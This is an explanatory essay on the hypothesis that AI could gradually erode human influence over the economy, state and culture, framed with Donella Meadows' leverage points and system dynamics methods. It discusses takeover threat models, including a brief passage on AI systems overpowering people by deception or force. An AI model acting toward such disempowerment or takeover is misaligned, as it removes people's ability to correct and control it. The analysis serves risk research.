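# Leverage points in complex systems and the gradual loss of human influence to AI

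## How AI could erode human influence, described as feedback loops

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change can greatly change the whole system's behavior. In 1999, Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist who worked with computer models of the world economy, published a list of twelve leverage points. She ranked them from weakest to strongest, starting with numbers such as tax rates and ending with a society's basic assumptions. Gradual disempowerment is the much newer hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any sudden takeover. Its proponents describe this loss as a set of feedback loops. Meadows' list covers such loops, so it can help people investigate where intervening would do the most good.

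### Stocks, flows and loops

Meadows explained the basic vocabulary with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. If 10 liters a minute run in and 8 run out, the tub gains 2 liters a minute. If someone turns the tap down to 9, the level still rises, but more slowly. A stock takes time to respond to a change in its flows, and this lag is called a delay. For example, a minute after someone pulls the plug on a full tub, it is still nearly full. Savings, trust and professional skill are also stocks.

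Someone who watches the water in a bathtub and adjusts the tap to keep it at a chosen level adds a balancing loop. When the water is above or below that level, they act to bring it closer. Delays make people overcorrect in such loops. When hot water takes twenty seconds to reach the tap, people keep turning the handle and scald themselves.

A bank balance shows the opposite kind of loop. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second, because the interest earns interest, and the balance doubles in about fourteen years. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change causes more of the same change. The 5 percent is its gain, which is how much the loop amplifies the change each time round. Reinforcing loops can also drive a decline, as when an overdrawn account incurs fees that deepen the overdraft.

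Most stocks are part of several feedback loops at once. If someone takes extra shifts whenever their account runs low, those shifts form a balancing loop that counteracts the fees. What happens to the account depends on which loop is stronger, which acts sooner, and whether the balancing loop keeps working. If this person loses the car they drive to work because of the debt, the extra shifts stop too.

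### Why institutions serve people, and what AI changes

Six researchers first circulated the argument for gradual disempowerment in January 2025, and a version appeared later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by explaining why governments, markets and media serve people as well as they do. One reason is explicit control, such as votes and consumer choice, and the other is that institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a firm needs workers and customers, and a broadcaster needs an audience. Because these people can withhold what they give, institutions have to take some account of what they want, even where they have no formal say. If AI can do the work, institutions no longer need people to do it and lose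 some of the pressure to consider what people want.

According to the argument, humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions. David Duvenaud, one of the six and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed this claim with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Competition drives the process. 80,000 Hours' introductory profile, *Gradual disempowerment*, sets out a plausible sequence. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals. The firm sees this as success, and the rivals copy it. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI's strategy and the share price drops, while officials find that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. People might notice only then that the systems are advancing proxies for success that have drifted away from what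 is good for people.

Each step in that sequence can make sense for whoever takes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the combined result as an accumulation of local and often rational delegations. It defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine which future people live in. No person or office holds that capacity, so nobody is in a position to notice it shrinking and refuse the next delegation.

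### A loop for the economy, the state and culture

In the economy, the loop runs through wages. Firms pay people, people spend the money, and firms therefore make what people want. Suppose a company replaces its bookkeepers with AI and its competitors follow. The share of income that goes to wages falls a little, and spending shifts from households towards companies buying chips, electricity and software. Investment follows demand, AI becomes cheaper and better, and companies replace another department. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines this process far advanced around 2049, with AI infrastructure absorbing the capital that industries serving people need. This scenario illustrates the loop but isn't evidence for it. Lower wages also need not mean less purchasing power, because households can own shares and governments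 can tax and redistribute. Whether governments would keep redistributing depends on the second loop.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the usual comparison with oil-funded states. It argues that governments that rely on oil rents instead of taxes on their citizens' work have less reason to look after those citizens, and that governments that rely on taxes from AI capital would be in the same position. This creates a feedback loop because such a government has strong reason to remove obstacles to more AI, while its citizens have less bargaining power.

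The paper overstates its case when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their people. The Gulf states show that people can live well and still have little say in how they are governed. Norway complicates the comparison further because it was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But the comparison may be too mild in one respect. Rulers of oil states still need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, whereas AI might replace those people.

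In culture, AI can create a feedback loop by changing people's tastes. A media company uses AI to produce more engaging material, audiences spend more time with it and come to prefer it, and the company makes more. Stories and customs used to spread only when people adopted them and passed them on, which put some limit on how much a custom could harm the people who followed it. Machines that write, recommend and converse weaken that limit. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. He adds that there is not yet conclusive evidence of AI replacing human relationships over the long term.

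These loops reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can buy influence over the rules, looser rules speed up adoption, and a public that gets its tastes and information largely from AI may not ask for different rules. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, a distorted culture leads to distorted politics, then to distorted economic regulation, then to faster AI adoption, which distorts culture further. The paper also claims that social media algorithms have already radicalized political debate and shifted elections, but it cites only one source for this, from 2014, which is weak support for a causal claim that researchers still dispute. Kulveit and colleagues add that efforts to protect one of the three systems can strain another further.

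### Human influence as a stock

The whole argument can be drawn as one diagram with human influence as the central stock. Human influence here means how much institutions' actions depend on what people want, through votes, work, spending, refusal or consent. New rights, education and organizing increase the stock, and each role that passes from people to AI reduces it. The strength of the evidence for the links around the stock varies considerably.

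| Link | Type of loop | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks, so institutions need fewer people | Reinforcing | Visible in some occupations, though the cause of a given layoff is often unclear |
| Institutions need people less, so human influence falls | Reinforcing | Conjecture for AI; oil states are a partial analogy |
| Human influence falls, so rules favor faster adoption | Reinforcing | AI companies already sway policymakers; a general loss of human influence as the cause is conjecture |
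| People delegate, lose skill, and delegate more | Reinforcing | Some signs in individuals; conjecture for whole institutions |
| AI shapes culture, so people demand less of the state and the market | Reinforcing | AI companions and recommendation systems are in wide use; the political effect is disputed |
| People feel the loss, then strike, vote or regulate, so adoption slows | Balancing | Observed, on a small scale so far |
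| Influence falls so low that strikes, votes and rules stop working | Disables the balancing loop | Conjecture |

People can also delegate part of their work to AI and keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, predicts that teams of humans and AI will compete with unaided humans before autonomous AI does. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work will drift away from those values even though a person is still formally responsible for it. This drift across society is an inference from patterns in individual use.

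*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) writes the skill link as an equation. Let H be human cognitive capacity and u the share of thinking that people hand to AI, from 0 to 1. Then

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

Practice builds capacity, H, at the rate a(1 − u), where u is the share of thinking people offload. Offloading erodes capacity at the rate buH, and r stands for outside help such as education. When r is zero, capacity settles where the two rates are equal, at H = a(1 − u)/(bu). That level is 4a/b if people offload a fifth of their thinking and a/(4b), one sixteenth as high, if they offload four fifths. Capacity falls gradually, like the water level in the bathtub, so the first years of heavy delegation can look harmless.

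Two further equations link human capacity to the quality of the data people produce, and data quality to the capability of AI models. Model capability does not appear in the equation for H, so it can affect human skill only by changing u, the amount people offload. If people offload more when models are good and less when they are bad, lower skill leads to worse data, worse models, less offloading and then a recovery of skill, which is a balancing loop. The decline reinforces itself only if people keep delegating because they can no longer manage without it, and the equations cannot establish whether people behave this way.

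Nobody has measured the central stock, human influence, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but offers the scale as conceptual shorthand, which leaves open whose influence counts and over which decisions. An essay on the *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework assumes institutions respond to people well enough today for corrective feedback to exist, and that a wrong estimate of this starting level would cast doubt on everything built on it. The objection seems right, but it is unclear whether it makes the risk larger or smaller. If institutions already ignore most people, AI has less influence to take away, but people also have less influence to resist with.

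### Relative, absolute and sudden loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks while their material lives may keep improving, roughly like citizens of a rich oil monarchy. In absolute disempowerment, which the paper compares to the condition of "cattle in an industrial farm", people can no longer secure even their own needs and depend on systems they cannot affect.

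Neither degree is necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. They could still be numerous and prosperous. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people would accept such a life under benevolent AI management, but worries that humanity could get there unintentionally and in a form that few would endorse.

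In a sudden takeover, by contrast, AI systems with goals of their own overpower people in a short time, by deception or force. Safety tests that look for deceptive or power-seeking systems are relevant to that danger, but an obedient trading system would pass them all and still contribute to the economic feedback loop. The two dangers can also compound, since a society that has already handed its infrastructure and army over to AI would be easier to overpower.

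### The objection that society will push back

In August 2026 Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a critique of gradual scenarios that focuses on their feedback loops. It covers the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both include only feedback that reinforces the risk, leave out conflict and organized resistance, and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

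The critique describes mechanisms that could change or reverse the loss of human influence. People act on their interpretation of events, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. They also organize against new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were. People who feel that a machine is restricting their freedom often resist it, even if others grow attached to it. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide outcome looks unlikely. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which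 reactions to AI's expected arrival become strong enough to redirect its development, so widespread belief in a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it from coming true.

Defenders have a good answer to part of this, because their argument already includes corrective feedback. Votes, strikes and consumer choice are balancing loops, and defenders claim that these loops weaken as institutions stop needing people. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work AI can do equally well does the employer little harm. Those workers have lost their means of correction, like the indebted worker who can no longer earn a way out of debt without a car. Sahoo describes a similar process in government, where delegation erodes the human capacity needed to contest it. The historical record supports the critics only moderately, since Jedlička concedes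 that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also grants that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that failed revolts can entrench the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

The point about divergence between countries is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that competition will push slower countries to catch up, but that is a prediction, and the claim that the loss will be global and permanent depends on it. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that human influence will decline smoothly and uniformly, but it does not show that resistance will be strong enough or early enough to stop the decline.

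People who accept most of the argument also disagree about timing. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that work on sudden takeovers and AI-assisted coups should come first, because a slow danger leaves time to study it as it unfolds and respond later with better knowledge and help from AI. This is persuasive if the capacity to respond stays roughly constant. If that capacity is part of the influence being lost, it shrinks during the wait, and the loss does not show up until someone tries to act. Elections come every few years and major laws take longer, while a firm can replace a department's software in months.

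Any such response starts with public awareness, which has begun to spread beyond specialists. On October 19, 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience and quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

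## Meadows' twelve places to intervene in a system

At a meeting about the new rules of world trade, Meadows thought the people there were inventing an enormous system without knowing how it would behave. The controls they had in mind, mostly small numerical adjustments and weak balancing loops, seemed to her far too feeble. So she wrote the first version of her list, with nine places to intervene, on a flip chart. The magazine *Whole Earth* published it in the winter of 1997, in an article that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted in 2015.

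In her 1999 essay *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*, Meadows expanded the list to twelve places. She separated delays from numbers, and buffers from physical stocks. She also made a full entry of an afterthought she had numbered 0 in 1997.

| Level (1999) | Place to intervene | Position in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | 9 |
| 11 | Size of buffers | Part of 8 |
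| 10 | Physical structure of stocks and flows | 8 |
| 9 | Length of delays | Part of 9 |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | 7 |
| 7 | Gain of reinforcing loops | 6 |
| 6 | Information flows | 5 |
| 5 | Rules | 4 |
| 4 | Power to change the system's own structure | 3 |
| 3 | Goals | 2 |
| 2 | Paradigm | 1 |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | 0 |

The two texts differ even on what Meadows wrote on the flip chart. The 1997 article places physical stocks and flows second from the bottom, while the 1999 essay's account of the same nine items places them above both kinds of feedback loop. Meadows called the list a work in progress, described its order as "slithery" and said that every item had exceptions. She supported the ranking with argument and long experience with models, so her reasons for each rank matter a good deal.

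### Numbers, buffers and physical structure

A parameter is a number that sets how strongly or quickly a flow responds, such as a tax rate, a minimum wage or a cap on campaign donations. Meadows put parameters at level 12 because changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. She counted most changes of personnel as parameter changes too, because a new official with the same information, rules and goals as the last one will do much the same things. Her example was the US national debt, which kept growing at varying speeds whichever party was in power, while Congress and successive presidents fought over tax rates and spending. The example became less convincing when the federal budget went into surplus in 1998, the year after her article appeared, and stayed there until 2001, helped by a strong economy and by tax increases and spending limits from earlier in the decade.

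A buffer, at level 11, is a stock that is large compared with the flows in and out of it. Lakes have fewer catastrophic floods than rivers for this reason, and a household with savings can get through a month without pay. Meadows thought enlarging a buffer could steady a whole system, but she ranked buffers low because most are physical and hard to enlarge, like a dam or the calcium in soil that neutralizes acid rain. A very large buffer also makes a system slow to adapt, which is one reason businesses keep small inventories.

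Level 10 is the physical arrangement of stocks and flows. Hungary's road network forced cross-country traffic through central Budapest, and traffic lights or speed limits could do little about the resulting delays and pollution. Meadows thought physical structure could have an enormous effect, but rebuilding it is slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible. For example, nobody can rearrange a baby-boom generation, which filled schools, then the job market, and then the pension system. She concluded that the leverage lies in designing the structure well from the start. By that reasoning, level 10 should rank higher in a system that people are still building.

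### Delays and feedback loops

Delays, at level 9, can make whole industries overcorrect, as people do with a hot tap that responds slowly. In Meadows' example, a power plant takes several years to build and then runs for about thirty, so most countries alternate between too much electricity capacity and too little. The effect of a delay depends on how long it is compared with how fast the system is changing. If damage becomes irreversible past some threshold, a long delay can carry the system over it before anyone responds.

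Meadows wrote that delays would be a high leverage point if they were easier to change, but people can't hurry the growth of a child or a forest. *Leverage Points*, a chapter in her posthumous 2008 book *Thinking in Systems*, recommends slowing the system down instead. She ranked delays low because they are hard to change, which is truer of physical delays than institutional ones. A parliament, for example, can shorten its own procedures or let a regulator act without waiting for a new law.

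Level 8 is the strength of balancing loops. A thermostat system has a goal (the temperature someone sets), a way to detect departures from it and a furnace to correct them. A fault in any of these weakens the loop. The loop must also be strong enough for what it is working against. A furnace that copes with a cold day will fail if someone opens all the windows. A balancing loop can become inadequate without anyone tampering with it, as traditional limits on fishing did when radar and drift nets allowed a few boats to wipe out the fish. Meadows also warned against removing emergency loops, such as a nuclear plant's backup cooling, on the grounds that they cost money and are seldom used.

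Meadows placed the gain of reinforcing loops one level higher. When soil erodes, it supports fewer plants, and with fewer roots to hold it, more soil erodes. Every such loop eventually stops, but erosion may continue until it reaches bedrock. She preferred reducing the gain over strengthening the balancing loops, because slower growth gives all of them more time to work. She compared this to slowing a car that is going too fast instead of asking for better brakes.

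### Information, rules and self-organization

The level 6 intervention is to give people information they did not have before, which can create a feedback loop where there was none. Meadows' examples include household electricity meters, public reports of factory emissions, and an imagined rule that every town or company on a river must draw its water downstream of its own waste pipe. The information has to reach people in a form that prompts the right response. If users of an aquifer learn only that the water is running out, they may race to pump what is left. Meadows argued that changing the flow of information is usually cheaper and easier than changing physical structure, though powerful people often resist such changes because they make them accountable.

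Level 5 is the system's rules, including incentives, punishments and constraints. Meadows asked her students to imagine a college where students graded the teachers, or where a class received one grade as a group. The same people in the same buildings would behave differently. She ranked constitutions as stronger than ordinary laws, and laws as stronger than informal agreements. Whoever can rewrite the rules has even more power, which is why lobbyists gather where legislators write laws. She complained that corporations had designed the trade system's rules and left the rest of society almost no way to influence them.

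Level 4 is a system's power to change its own structure, which Meadows called self-organization. Evolution does this in living things, and invention and social revolution do it in societies. Self-organization needs a varied stock of material and a way to test new combinations, such as DNA and natural selection in evolution, or accumulated science and what buyers, governments or foundations will pay for in technology. Meadows ranked self-organization above rules because a system capable of it can add or remove rules, loops, information flows and physical structure. People intervene at this level by protecting variety and leaving room for experiments. Those in charge tend to dislike this because they can't control the results.

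### Goals and paradigms

The goals at level 3 are those of whole systems. A thermostat setting is also a goal, but Meadows considered it a minor one. She thought the real aim of corporations was to grow and bring customers, suppliers and regulators under more control, and that profit, which most would name as their goal, was only a condition for staying in business. She ranked goals above self-organization because people direct their inventiveness toward them. Genetic engineering, for instance, will develop differently if companies use it to create marketable products than if others use it for another purpose. A change of personnel can also matter a great deal at this level. Meadows credited Ronald Reagan with changing behavior across the United States by insisting on a new goal, getting government out of people's way.

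A paradigm, at level 2, is the shared and mostly unstated assumptions from which goals and rules arise. Meadows' examples included the beliefs that growth is good and that a person can own land. Egyptians built pyramids because they believed in an afterlife, and people build skyscrapers in modern cities because they believe downtown space is extremely valuable. She argued that if the assumptions change, the goals, rules and physical structure will follow.

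Level 1 is the ability to hold any paradigm loosely, knowing that none is completely true, and to choose one that suits the purpose. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, complains that Meadows' account of the strongest levels drifts toward the spiritual and gives readers no clear way to use them. The complaint is fair for level 1, which is an attitude a person can adopt, because it is hard to say how a government or company would apply it.

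### Two reasons for a rank

Meadows' ranking reflects both how much a change would do and how easy it would be to make. Numbers such as tax rates rank low because changing them has little effect, although a legislature can do it with one vote. Buffers, physical structure and delays rank low mainly because they are hard to change, although she thought their effects could be very large. Information flows rank higher partly because they are easier to change.

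Meadows anticipated the objection that paradigms should rank near the bottom because they are hard to change. She answered that changing a paradigm involves nothing physical, expensive or even slow, since one person can see the world differently in a millisecond. But she conceded that societies resist challenges to their paradigms more strongly than any other change. At the end of the 1997 article, she extended this to the whole list, writing that systems resist change more at higher leverage points.

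So physical difficulty lowers a leverage point's rank in her scheme, but social resistance does not. This is partly reasonable, since no campaign can make a forest grow faster, while public opinion has sometimes shifted within a few years. But how quickly one person can change their mind is little evidence of how quickly a society will. For anyone choosing where to put their effort, a campaign that fails because people refuse to listen is as useless as a dam that nobody can afford to enlarge. It seems better to judge effect and difficulty separately. Physical structure and paradigms then look rather similar, because both have large effects and are very hard to change, even though she ranks them eight levels apart.

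Later writers often treat more powerful leverage points as if they were always harder to change. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations' development goals, describes shallow points as relatively easy to change but weak, and deep ones as harder to change but potentially transformative. That description fits tax rates and paradigms well, but not Hungary's road network, which is shallow on Meadows' list and extremely hard to rebuild.

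How hard it is to change a system also depends on who is trying. Murphy notes that a policymaker can change rules much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better with a weaker leverage point within reach. A single ranking could perhaps order changes by their effect on a system, but the best place to start would still depend on who is acting.

### When a number has leverage

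Meadows made an important exception for numbers. They become leverage points when they enter a range that sets off something at a deeper level. Suppose 100 people have flu and each infects 3 others, who each infect 3 more. As long as there are still plenty of people to infect, the tenth round of infection produces about 5.9 million new cases. If each person infects 2.8 others instead, the tenth round still produces about 3 million. If each person infects 1.1 others, the tenth round produces about 260 new cases and the number is rising. The same reduction of 0.2, to 0.9, lowers that to about 35, and the outbreak is dying out.

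Interest rates and birth rates can be critical numbers because they set the strength of reinforcing loops. Meadows thought such numbers were much rarer than people suppose, since most systems have evolved or been designed to stay out of sensitive ranges. In a computer model of the world economy, raising the growth rate of capital eventually turned steady growth into oscillation and then chaos, but only at unrealistic rates, equivalent to the economy doubling in size within a year.

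The exception also shows a problem with the categories. The length of a delay, the strength of a balancing loop and the gain of a reinforcing loop are all numbers, so a measure that changes a number could belong at level 12, 9, 8 or 7, depending on what the number controls.

### Where a tax belongs

Taxes are the clearest case because Meadows put them at several levels. They are among her standard examples of numbers, at level 12. If a government raises its sales tax from 8 to 9 percent, the treasury collects more money and usually little else changes.

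Meadows lists pollution taxes at level 8, among her examples of ways to strengthen balancing loops. Unlike an ordinary sales tax, a pollution tax rises with the problem it is meant to correct. A factory that emits more pays more, which pushes emissions back down.

In the 1999 essay, Meadows put progressive income taxes and inheritance taxes at level 7 because they reduce the gain of the reinforcing loop by which wealth produces more wealth. If a tax takes 40 percent of a 5 percent annual return, a fortune grows at 3 percent a year and doubles in about 23 years instead of 14.

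Meadows also used taxes as an example at deeper levels. Under information flows, she imagined tax forms on which people specified the services their money must pay for. Under paradigms, she repeated a saying of Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who had trained her. He held that whatever the tax law is, people will use exemptions, cheating and constant pressure on the rules to push the actual tax burden toward what society considers fair. If Forrester was right, a change in tax rates will last only where it fits that shared idea of fairness.

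A measure's level therefore depends on what it does in the system, and its legal form is not enough to determine it. If a pollution tax costs a factory less than cleaning up, the factory pays and keeps polluting while the treasury collects some money, so in practice the tax works at level 12. Classifying a measure means tracing which flow it changes, whether it responds to the problem, and which loops it strengthens or weakens. Depending on its design, a tax on AI could simply raise revenue, or it could also slow the loop in which profits from AI pay for more AI.

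### From twelve levels to four groups

Sustainability researchers now often use a shorter version of the list. In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017) put the twelve levels into four groups: parameters (12 to 10), feedbacks (9 to 7), design (6 to 4) and intent (3 to 1). *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* gives an example from conservation. The share of land under protection is a parameter, a right of other species to persist is part of design, and respecting nature instead of exploiting it is a matter of intent.

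Four groups are easier to teach than twelve places, and easier to apply to a large body of evidence. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in a review also called *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, used them to sort 301 studies of food and energy systems. They assigned 41 percent of their classifications to parameters, 17 percent to feedbacks, 37 percent to design and 5 percent to intent. These figures show what researchers chose to study, not which interventions work.

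The 2017 article also proposed that intent shapes design, design shapes feedbacks, and all three together limit what adjusting parameters can achieve. Influence may also run the other way, for instance if learning more about the effects of climate change changes what people want. Abson and colleagues left the strength of these influences to future research.

*‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential* (Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski et al., 2025) looks for such connections in southwestern Ethiopia. The national government wanted higher farm output and more cash income, and had plans and institutions to support these goals. Local communities wanted secure livelihoods and had long-standing customs of sharing labor and knowledge. A list of separate levels would not show that the goals, institutions and daily practices supported one another in each case, or that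 the institutions of the government, which had more power, were eroding the local ones.

The shorter scheme loses some of Meadows' most useful distinctions. Its parameters category includes both tax rates, which are easy to change, and road networks, which are hard to change. It groups reinforcing and balancing loops together as feedbacks, so it omits her advice to slow reinforcing loops before strengthening balancing ones. It also treats publishing a fact and changing who writes the law as the same kind of intervention, design.

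Some cases are still hard to classify with only four groups. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations*, which applies the groups to businesses, lists rewards for customers who bring their own mugs under feedbacks. But rewards are incentives, which Meadows counted as rules, and rules belong to design. Dorninger and colleagues describe taxes as parameters but allow a single intervention to count at several levels. An inheritance tax could then be both a parameter, because it is a tax, and a feedback, because of its effect on large fortunes.

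## Whether the ranking of leverage points is correct

Meadows argued for her ranking but did not test it. Anyone who uses it to decide where to intervene relies on four premises:

1. An analyst can tell which level a measure belongs to.
2. Changes at deeper levels have larger effects.
3. People neglect the deep levels and put most of their effort into shallow ones.
4. An analyst who has found a leverage point can know which way to push it.

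The ranking could be correct even if people already worked at every level and often pushed in the wrong direction. But the advice that usually comes with it, to put more effort into goals and paradigms, depends on all four premises.

### Telling the levels apart

Taxes and many other measures can belong at several levels. *Systems change for the social determinants of health* sorts the recommendations of major reports on health inequality by Meadows' levels. It leaves out a global report, because a recommendation such as good childhood education might need very little intervention in one country and a change of paradigm in another.

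Health researchers have also merged the twelve levels into five. *The ENCOMPASS framework*, a guide to evaluating public health programs, calls these five "more mutually exclusive", which implies that some overlap remains. It gives food prices that reflect the costs of pollution and using up natural resources as one example of changing a system's goals, but Meadows put pollution taxes, which push prices in that direction, five levels below goals.

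In *Using a leverage points perspective to compare social-ecological systems* (2022), Fischer, Abson and colleagues condensed more than 60 of their own publications on farming regions in Australia, Romania and Ethiopia into one-sentence findings, then sorted these into parameters, feedbacks, design and intent. They acknowledge that choosing the findings and judging how strongly each applied to a region was partly subjective, but say they knew the regions well and agreed on the results. Agreement within a team that has worked together for years is weak evidence that outsiders would sort the findings the same way. A better test would be to have several people sort the same measures separately and count how often they chose the same level.

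Most people could probably tell a higher tax rate from a new national goal. They would agree less often about which of two neighboring levels a policy belongs to, so a difference of one or two places on the list shouldn't decide between two policies.

### Whether deeper changes have larger effects

The direct way to test the ranking is to collect many interventions, assign each to a level and compare what they achieved. No study seems to have done this in sustainability research or public health, though work on leverage points is spread over so many fields that one may exist.

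Researchers mostly apply the ranking without testing it. Bolton, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *The Public Health 12 framework*, adapted the twelve levels for public health, where few projects have the time and money for simulation models. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural American veterans' access to primary care, uses the ranking to help set priorities. Distance rules decide which veterans can get care outside the government's own clinics. The study puts these rules near the weak end of the ranking and a switch to a single-payer health system near the strong end.

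Replacing a country's health system would presumably change more than adjusting a distance rule, but it would also take far more money, legislation and political effort. A fair test would therefore compare what equal amounts of effort achieve. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the effort behind both a new distance rule and a new paradigm.

The review of food and energy research by Dorninger and colleagues comes closest to comparing outcomes. They recorded the outcome that each paper attributed to its intervention, and found that lower emissions, more efficient technology and new income came largely from changes to parameters. However, they combined observed outcomes with ones that researchers had only proposed, and they did not measure how large any of them were. So although the result appears to count against Meadows's ranking, it provides little evidence about effect size in either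 direction.

The best argument for the premise is theoretical. Fischer and colleagues hypothesize that deeper levels have greater influence because deep features constrain shallow ones. Their example is the European Union's farm policy, which added environmental measures but did not halt biodiversity loss. In their view, rules that favor large industrial farms overwhelmed these measures, and those rules came from a belief in maximizing output.

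This failure is consistent with Meadows' ranking, but also with the simpler explanation that the environmental measures were too weak and stricter ones would have worked. Defenders of the ranking can reply that institutions built around industrial farming would never adopt stricter measures. That may be true, but then the deep levels matter because they prevent large changes in the numbers, and such changes might still be very effective wherever someone manages to make them.

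### Finding leverage inside a model

Researchers can get more precise answers from system dynamics, the method Forrester founded for modeling stocks, flows and feedback loops. The simplest technique is a sensitivity test, in which they change one number, run the model again and compare the results.

In a small model of yeast, changing one number affects the population's peak far more than changing another. Yeast cells multiply and produce alcohol, which slows their multiplication and eventually kills them. With the settings from *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019), the population starts at 1, peaks at about 37 and then collapses. If each cell produces half as much alcohol, the peak rises to about 74. If cells instead die twice as fast at any given alcohol level, the peak falls by only about 2 percent.

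The model also supports part of what Meadows wrote about numbers. If each cell produces any alcohol at all, the alcohol accumulates and the population eventually collapses. Changing the amount alters the size and timing of the peak but does not prevent the collapse. A drain that removed a fixed share of the alcohol each hour would prevent it, and the population would settle at a steady level. The drain is either a change to physical structure (level 10) or a new balancing loop (level 8). Both levels are in the weaker half of Meadows' list, but here a change at either one can decide whether the yeast survive.

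Eigenvalue elasticity analysis, a more mathematical technique, treats a model's behavior as a mixture of simple patterns, such as growth, decay and oscillation. Each pattern has a number called an eigenvalue, which determines how fast it grows, fades or repeats. The analyst calculates the percentage change in an eigenvalue when the gain of one loop rises by 1 percent.

Suppose a savings account earns 5 percent interest a year and its owner withdraws 3 percent, so the balance grows by 2 percent. If the interest loop becomes 1 percent stronger, the interest rate rises from 5 to 5.05 percent and growth rises from 2 to 2.05 percent. That is a 2.5 percent increase in growth, so the elasticity is 2.5. The elasticity for withdrawals is −1.5, so the interest loop has more leverage over growth in this account. If the owner withdrew 4 percent, the elasticities would be 5 and −4, so even in this simple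 model the amount of leverage depends on the current numbers.

The method requires smooth equations, and many models don't have them. To apply it to a model of service quality, one researcher had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which changed the simulation's results. Schoenberg and colleagues also note that the method finds leverage points in the real system only if the model represents that system accurately.

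Their own method, Loops That Matter, avoids rewriting the model. For each time step, it calculates how much a change in one variable, x, contributed to the change in another, z:

link score = |Δₓz / Δz| × sign(Δₓz / Δx)

Here Δz is the total change in z, Δx is the change in x, and Δₓz is the change in z that x alone would have caused. Suppose a shop sells 10 more loaves after advertising and cutting its price, and the price cut alone would have sold 8 more. The link from price to sales has a score of −0.8, which is negative because a lower price raises sales. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives the loop's score. A loop is dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change across all the model's stocks during the period.

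In the yeast model, the dominant loop changes three times.

| Time in the simulation | Dominant loop | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 51.5 | More cells produce more cells | Reinforcing |
| 52 to 66 | Alcohol slows multiplication | Balancing |
| 66.5 to 75 | Alcohol kills more cells | Balancing |
| 75.5 to 100 | Cells die off, leaving fewer to die | Balancing |

No single ranking of these loops holds for the whole simulation, and a dominant loop is not always the best place to intervene. Schoenberg and colleagues also analyzed a model of a company that hires and fires workers to keep its inventory at a target level. As they raised the time needed to hire or fire from 1 to 6 to 11, the swings in the workforce became larger and lasted longer, although the same loop dominated in all three runs. The company could therefore steady its workforce by shortening this delay, which is a level 9 intervention.

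Several methods give similar accounts of the yeast model, but their agreement does not show that the model is right. Its formula for births wrongly gives negative values once alcohol passes 11 units. Schoenberg and colleagues knew about this error but kept the formula so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. Their method gives every loop a score of zero when nothing in the model is changing, so it cannot analyze a system at rest. Hayward and Roach, in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, attribute modelers' slow adoption of such methods partly to confusion about what the scores mean.

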